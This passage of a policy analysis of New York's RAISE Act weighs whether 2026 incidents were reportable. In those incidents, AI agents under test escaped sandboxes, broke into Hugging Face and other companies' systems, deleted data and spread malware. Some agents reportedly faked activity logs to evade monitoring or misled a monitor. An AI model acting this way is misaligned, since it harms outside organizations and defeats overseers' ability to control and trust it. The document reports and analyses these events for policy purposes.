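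The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk raises a different free speech problem. A state can punish misleading claims made to sell a product, but an executive might also discuss AI risks in a newspaper essay or before a legislature, where speech usually gets much stronger protection. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces the problem, and James could avoid most of it by enforcing the ban only against product claims and safety documents.

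### The clause on federal reporting

The act allows DIGIT to accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. If the federal government created such a rule and DIGIT accepted it, a developer could meet both governments' requirements with the same report. This would make it harder to argue that New York's reporting requirement obstructs a federal reporting system.

The clause can't protect the act from Congress, because a federal statute that barred states from regulating AI development could displace the whole act, including the clause. The clause also covers only incident reports and can't help until a federal rule exists.

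It could create a new dispute, because James could seek a state penalty for a bad report to a federal agency. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court blocked state claims that a company had deceived the federal agency that approves medical devices, because policing such deception was the agency's job. A developer accused of misleading a federal AI regulator would probably cite that case.

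### Who should set the rules?

Trump's best argument is that companies that can't practically build a different model for each state may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so voters in Texas or Ohio live with choices made in Albany or Sacramento. Large companies can also afford lawyers to track 50 sets of rules more easily than start-ups can. The start-up argument is weaker against the RAISE Act, whose heaviest duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue.

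The frontier safety laws are also less of a patchwork than the order suggests. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, find "minor but meaningful" differences between the two states' laws but think their convergence matters more. The laws are similar largely because Hochul chose to use California's text as a base. The similarity might not last, since Illinois has added an audit requirement and New York legislators are planning a second RAISE Act.

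Hochul argues that states must act because Washington has not. When she signed the RAISE Act, she presented it as part of a common standard with California while the federal government lagged behind. Many states have acted on the same reasoning. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's order.

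Her argument justifies state laws as long as there is no federal one. It is a weaker reason to keep the RAISE Act if Congress adopts equal or stronger protections, because developers would then do much of the same work twice. Giving up New York's law for the House draft would be unwise if the draft's federal duties proved weaker. Giving it up for the Senate's proposed power to block unsafe models could be worthwhile, provided the federal government had the staff and the will to use that power.

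The large developers mostly want a national standard but disagree about what states should do in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, while also calling for federal legislation. Anthropic's Sarah Heck told The New York Times that the laws in New York and California should inspire Congress to build on them. In 2025, Anthropic also opposed the ten-year ban on state laws, while Google asked the White House to support federal preemption of state laws on frontier models.

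OpenAI's president has donated to Leading the Future, the group that campaigned against Alex Bores, which complicates the company's position. The donations were not company policy, but legislators can reasonably ask what kind of federal law OpenAI would accept, and whether it would support the RAISE Act until Congress legislates.

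## Would the office have learned of the AI incidents of 2026?

DIGIT would probably have learned of the year's best-known AI incidents from the companies' public statements, not from reports under the RAISE Act. Between January and July 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of outside organizations. If the act had been in force all year, OpenAI might have had to report its incident, though lawyers could argue either way. Anthropic probably would not have had to report any of its four incidents.

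### What the models reached

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out of the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents (copies of a model working on their own) ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data. The agents also gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI.

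Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Others ran on the already released GPT-5.6 Sol and copied some private test data into a public dataset. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody reported an injury.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models entered real systems during hacking tests, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. In all four, the instructions told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup left it connected.

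- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, and then reached a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January.

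### The four kinds of reportable incident

The table applies the definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* to these events.

| Kind of critical safety incident | OpenAI's incident | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of model weights, causing death or injury | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that came to pass | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
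| Loss of control, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Deception of the developer, outside a test designed to elicit it, showing materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable | Probably not |

The agents' conduct fits part of the definition of catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control. But they did not cause harm on the scale the definition describes. A lawyer for the state could argue that the risk came to pass when the agents escaped, so even minor harm would count. That reading is strained, because the act defines the risk by the mass harm it could cause.

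OpenAI's incident also looks like a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but without an injury it falls outside the third category. If the agents had disrupted a hospital's computers and a patient had been hurt, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

To fall in the fourth category, an incident must meet several conditions. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the July incident against each condition and found it unclear whether New York, California or Illinois required a report. All three states define a critical safety incident identically.

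They thought deception was possible but hard to establish, since in July outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, an independent report by the research group METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. A fake log is a fairly clear example of deception, and would meet this condition if the agents faked it to get around OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agents mainly exploited technical flaws, and that many described their plans openly in reasoning the company could read.

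The exception for tests is a weaker defense because it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior," meaning the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exception more broadly and says that California's law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But some of the agents had also been communicating and using the internet without permission since May, during training runs that were not evaluations.

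The hardest condition to meet is that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the July incident was too remote from mass injury or damage to meet it easily. OpenAI's later account supports the opposing argument, because the company called the incident a "warning shot" and said its models were reaching a level that could allow a real loss of control. But the act sets no baseline for measuring an increase in risk.

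California's officials took the narrow view. On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. DIGIT would not have to follow that interpretation, and Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their full findings. OpenAI could reasonably have decided not to report the hack based on the facts known in July, but by September a cautious company would probably have reported it.

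In New York, OpenAI could also have argued that the RAISE Act did not apply to its internal model. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, a limit that California's law does not contain, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The internal model had no customers in New York, so OpenAI could have made this argument unless it had developed or run the model partly in the state. Exempting the model would be odd, since Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York City. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol would weaken OpenAI's argument, but only for what that model did.

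### Did Claude deceive Anthropic?

Anthropic's incidents are easier to classify. In its September assessment, Anthropic called the models' behavior misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the company intended. But the company found that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, and it saw no attempt to evade oversight. The models also had no barrier to get around because their internet connection was already open.

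Anthropic drew these conclusions about its own products, and it has agreed to let METR investigate independently. Some of the evidence on Mythos 5 is less reassuring. When researchers questioned the model afterward, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it no outsider would see its answers. Anthropic also found that the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation would have misled one of its newer monitoring systems.

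A lawyer could call those claims deceptive. Anthropic attributes them to the model's bias toward evidence that let it continue the task. If that is right, the model misled the monitor because its bias had led it to wrong conclusions, which is hard to describe as using deceptive techniques against its developer.

### Quarterly summaries and release reports

DIGIT would probably have learned little from the summaries of risk from in-house use, and learned it late. By the end of June, when DIGIT might have received one, an OpenAI team had already seen agents using the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the agents' communications were, so the company would probably have left them out. The next summary, at the end of September, would have arrived five weeks after OpenAI's full public report.

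Large developers have had to send California similar summaries since January 2026, under a clause reproduced in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them mentioned the incidents. New York's rule is slightly stricter, because California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule without the state's agreement.

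The office would have learned even less from release reports. OpenAI had no plans to release its internal model, so it would not have had to publish a report on it. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behavior in earlier system cards, but says its pre-release checks did not warn it of misalignment this severe. It also could not have mentioned the January incident, which it did not find until August, when it released Opus 4.6.

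### Reports from outsiders

A report from Hugging Face could have been DIGIT's earliest useful warning. The company had detected the intrusion itself and announced on July 16 that an AI agent was responsible. That was five days before OpenAI said whose models were involved. Hugging Face could have sent DIGIT the same information through the channel for public reports, though DIGIT would have been free to ignore it.

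If DIGIT had taken the report seriously, it could have asked each large developer's registered contact on July 16 whether the company was running hacking tests. OpenAI's agents were still attacking the company's own research systems then, and its security team did not notice until July 19. The question might have prompted an earlier check, even though the act does not clearly require a company to answer.

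This route would have failed in most of Anthropic's cases. The first two organizations the company reached had not noticed the intrusions, so they had nothing to report. Outside testers are another possible source of reports. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute found while testing Mythos 5 and reported on August 4.

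### Did the companies follow their own frameworks?

A developer can break its published framework without having a reportable incident, so Attorney General Letitia James could investigate even if DIGIT had received no report. She could ask OpenAI about its monitoring. By its own account, the company had monitors that read its models' reasoning but did not run them on the tests involved. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

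Whether OpenAI broke a promise would depend on the wording of its framework. If the framework committed the company to monitoring all high-risk testing, there would be a strong case that it did, but a commitment to use "appropriate" safeguards would leave much more room for argument. Mission Local reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. An investigation can uncover details that a brief incident report would leave out, but it usually starts after the public knows that something went wrong.

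### How soon the companies spoke

The table compares the companies' actual disclosures with the deadline they would have faced if each incident had been reportable and the 72 hours had started when the company recognized it.

| Incident | Company recognized it | Public disclosure | Report due to DIGIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 20 | July 21 | July 23 |
| Anthropic's first three | July 24 | July 30 | July 27 |
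| Anthropic's fourth | August | September | Three days after discovery |

OpenAI told the public two days before it would have had to tell DIGIT. For Anthropic's first three incidents, a legal deadline would have given DIGIT up to three days' notice. Anthropic contacted the affected organizations on July 27, the day a report would have been due.

OpenAI's deadline could be read more strictly, since a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the 72 hours. An internal team had seen some of the unauthorized activity in late May, about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. If that team's knowledge counted as the company's, and the early signs were serious enough to qualify, OpenAI would have missed the deadline by weeks. OpenAI accepts that some signals should have led to an earlier response, but an odd event in a training run is much weaker evidence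 of an incident than a break-in at another company.

No reporting deadline could have helped with incidents that Anthropic had not noticed, so better monitoring would have done more than faster reporting. Anthropic's first July disclosure concerned events from as early as April, and the company found the January incident only after about seven months.

The companies also published far more than the short incident report New York would have required. The first post about the hack, OpenAI (2026), explained what kind of test the company was running, which safeguards it had turned off and how the models had behaved.

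But OpenAI chose what to include, and its first post omitted the agents' cooperation and the warning signs in May. Fortune (2026) reported that two days later the company's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was continuing. OpenAI published its full technical account on August 26. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, released their independent review the same day, but they had agreed to study only 18 days of activity and not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, involving a German website.

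A quick account of an incident can be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September, it had decided that this description relied too heavily on what Claude had said about its own beliefs. A company that had made the same mistake in a report to DIGIT could have amended the report.

### The case for a wider definition

Arnold and Llerena argue that the fourth category of the present definition requires a company to establish that a model has become more dangerous before it has to report, even though the state collects incident reports to find that out. The other three categories mostly cover disasters that officials would hear about anyway. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and of unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards.

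California, whose text New York largely copied, deliberately required actual harm. A 2025 California Assembly analysis lists that requirement among the amendments to the state's bill. New York's own June 2025 bill had a broader list, and OpenAI's incident would have fit at least two items on it: failed controls and a model acting without a user's request. The state would still have needed evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

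OpenAI now supports wider coverage. In August, it asked California to extend the state's AI law to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company proposed covering behavior that could bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise the outsider's confidential information. That wording would probably cover the Hugging Face incident and at least most of Anthropic's incidents. It would not cover agents that escaped a test but stayed inside the developer's network, as OpenAI's did at first.

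Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, go further and call for independent incident reporting that includes freely available models and the agents people build with them. Their concern is reasonable, because a small model can also do damage with enough access. But such reporting would mean supervising many thousands of developers and users, which is a very different job from the one New York has given DIGIT.

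### The case for a narrow one

A spokesperson for California's emergency office defended the current threshold, telling Mission Local that the state's law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." A regulator with few technical staff can easily miss a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones.

A duty to report every sign of unexpected internet access would be useless. When Anthropic checked about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access, the first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review, but the full search found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four the company already knew about. A duty to report every attempt to cheat on a test would also be useless, since METR has found that models try this routinely.

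A very broad duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to search, and a company that expected each discovery to bring a fine might search less carefully. Reporting also takes time from the people trying to contain an incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief initial notice, followed by details once the company has the problem under control.

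These are good arguments against reporting every anomaly, but they have little force against a duty to report when a model enters an outside organization's systems without permission. The two companies' main disclosures describe five such incidents, and DIGIT could manage several times that number. The affected organization also has an obvious interest in a prompt investigation.

Another argument for leaving the definition alone is that it aligns with California's. A developer can currently make one decision about whether an event is reportable in New York, California and Illinois, though the deadlines differ. But on November 18, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended expanding incident reporting and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move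 quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If California widens its definition, New York would have to do the same to stay aligned.

### Could DIGIT widen reporting by itself?

DIGIT could clarify the existing definition fairly safely. For example, it could say that the exception for tests applies only to tests of deception, or that faking activity logs counts as a deceptive technique. Such guidance would have made a report from OpenAI more likely, but it would not have covered Anthropic's incidents if the models deceived nobody. A court could still disagree with DIGIT's reading of the act.

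DIGIT cannot remove the words "death or bodily injury" from the statute. It might use its power over additional reporting requirements to create a separate category of report, such as a notice that a model has entered an outside system. The act's examples of such requirements include nothing like this, but they are not exhaustive. A developer could object that DIGIT was restoring part of the broader list that legislators dropped after June 2025.

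Confidentiality would also be a problem, because the act's exemption from public records requests would not clearly cover a new kind of notice. DIGIT would face less resistance asking for more detail about incidents that already meet the definition, since the act specifically mentions information after an incident.

A new statute would be more reliable. Legislators could drop the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control, and make unauthorized access to other organizations' systems a reportable incident. They could also extend the confidentiality rules to these reports and allow more than 72 hours for less urgent ones. They could make these changes in the second RAISE Act in 2027, without waiting for DIGIT's first annual report.
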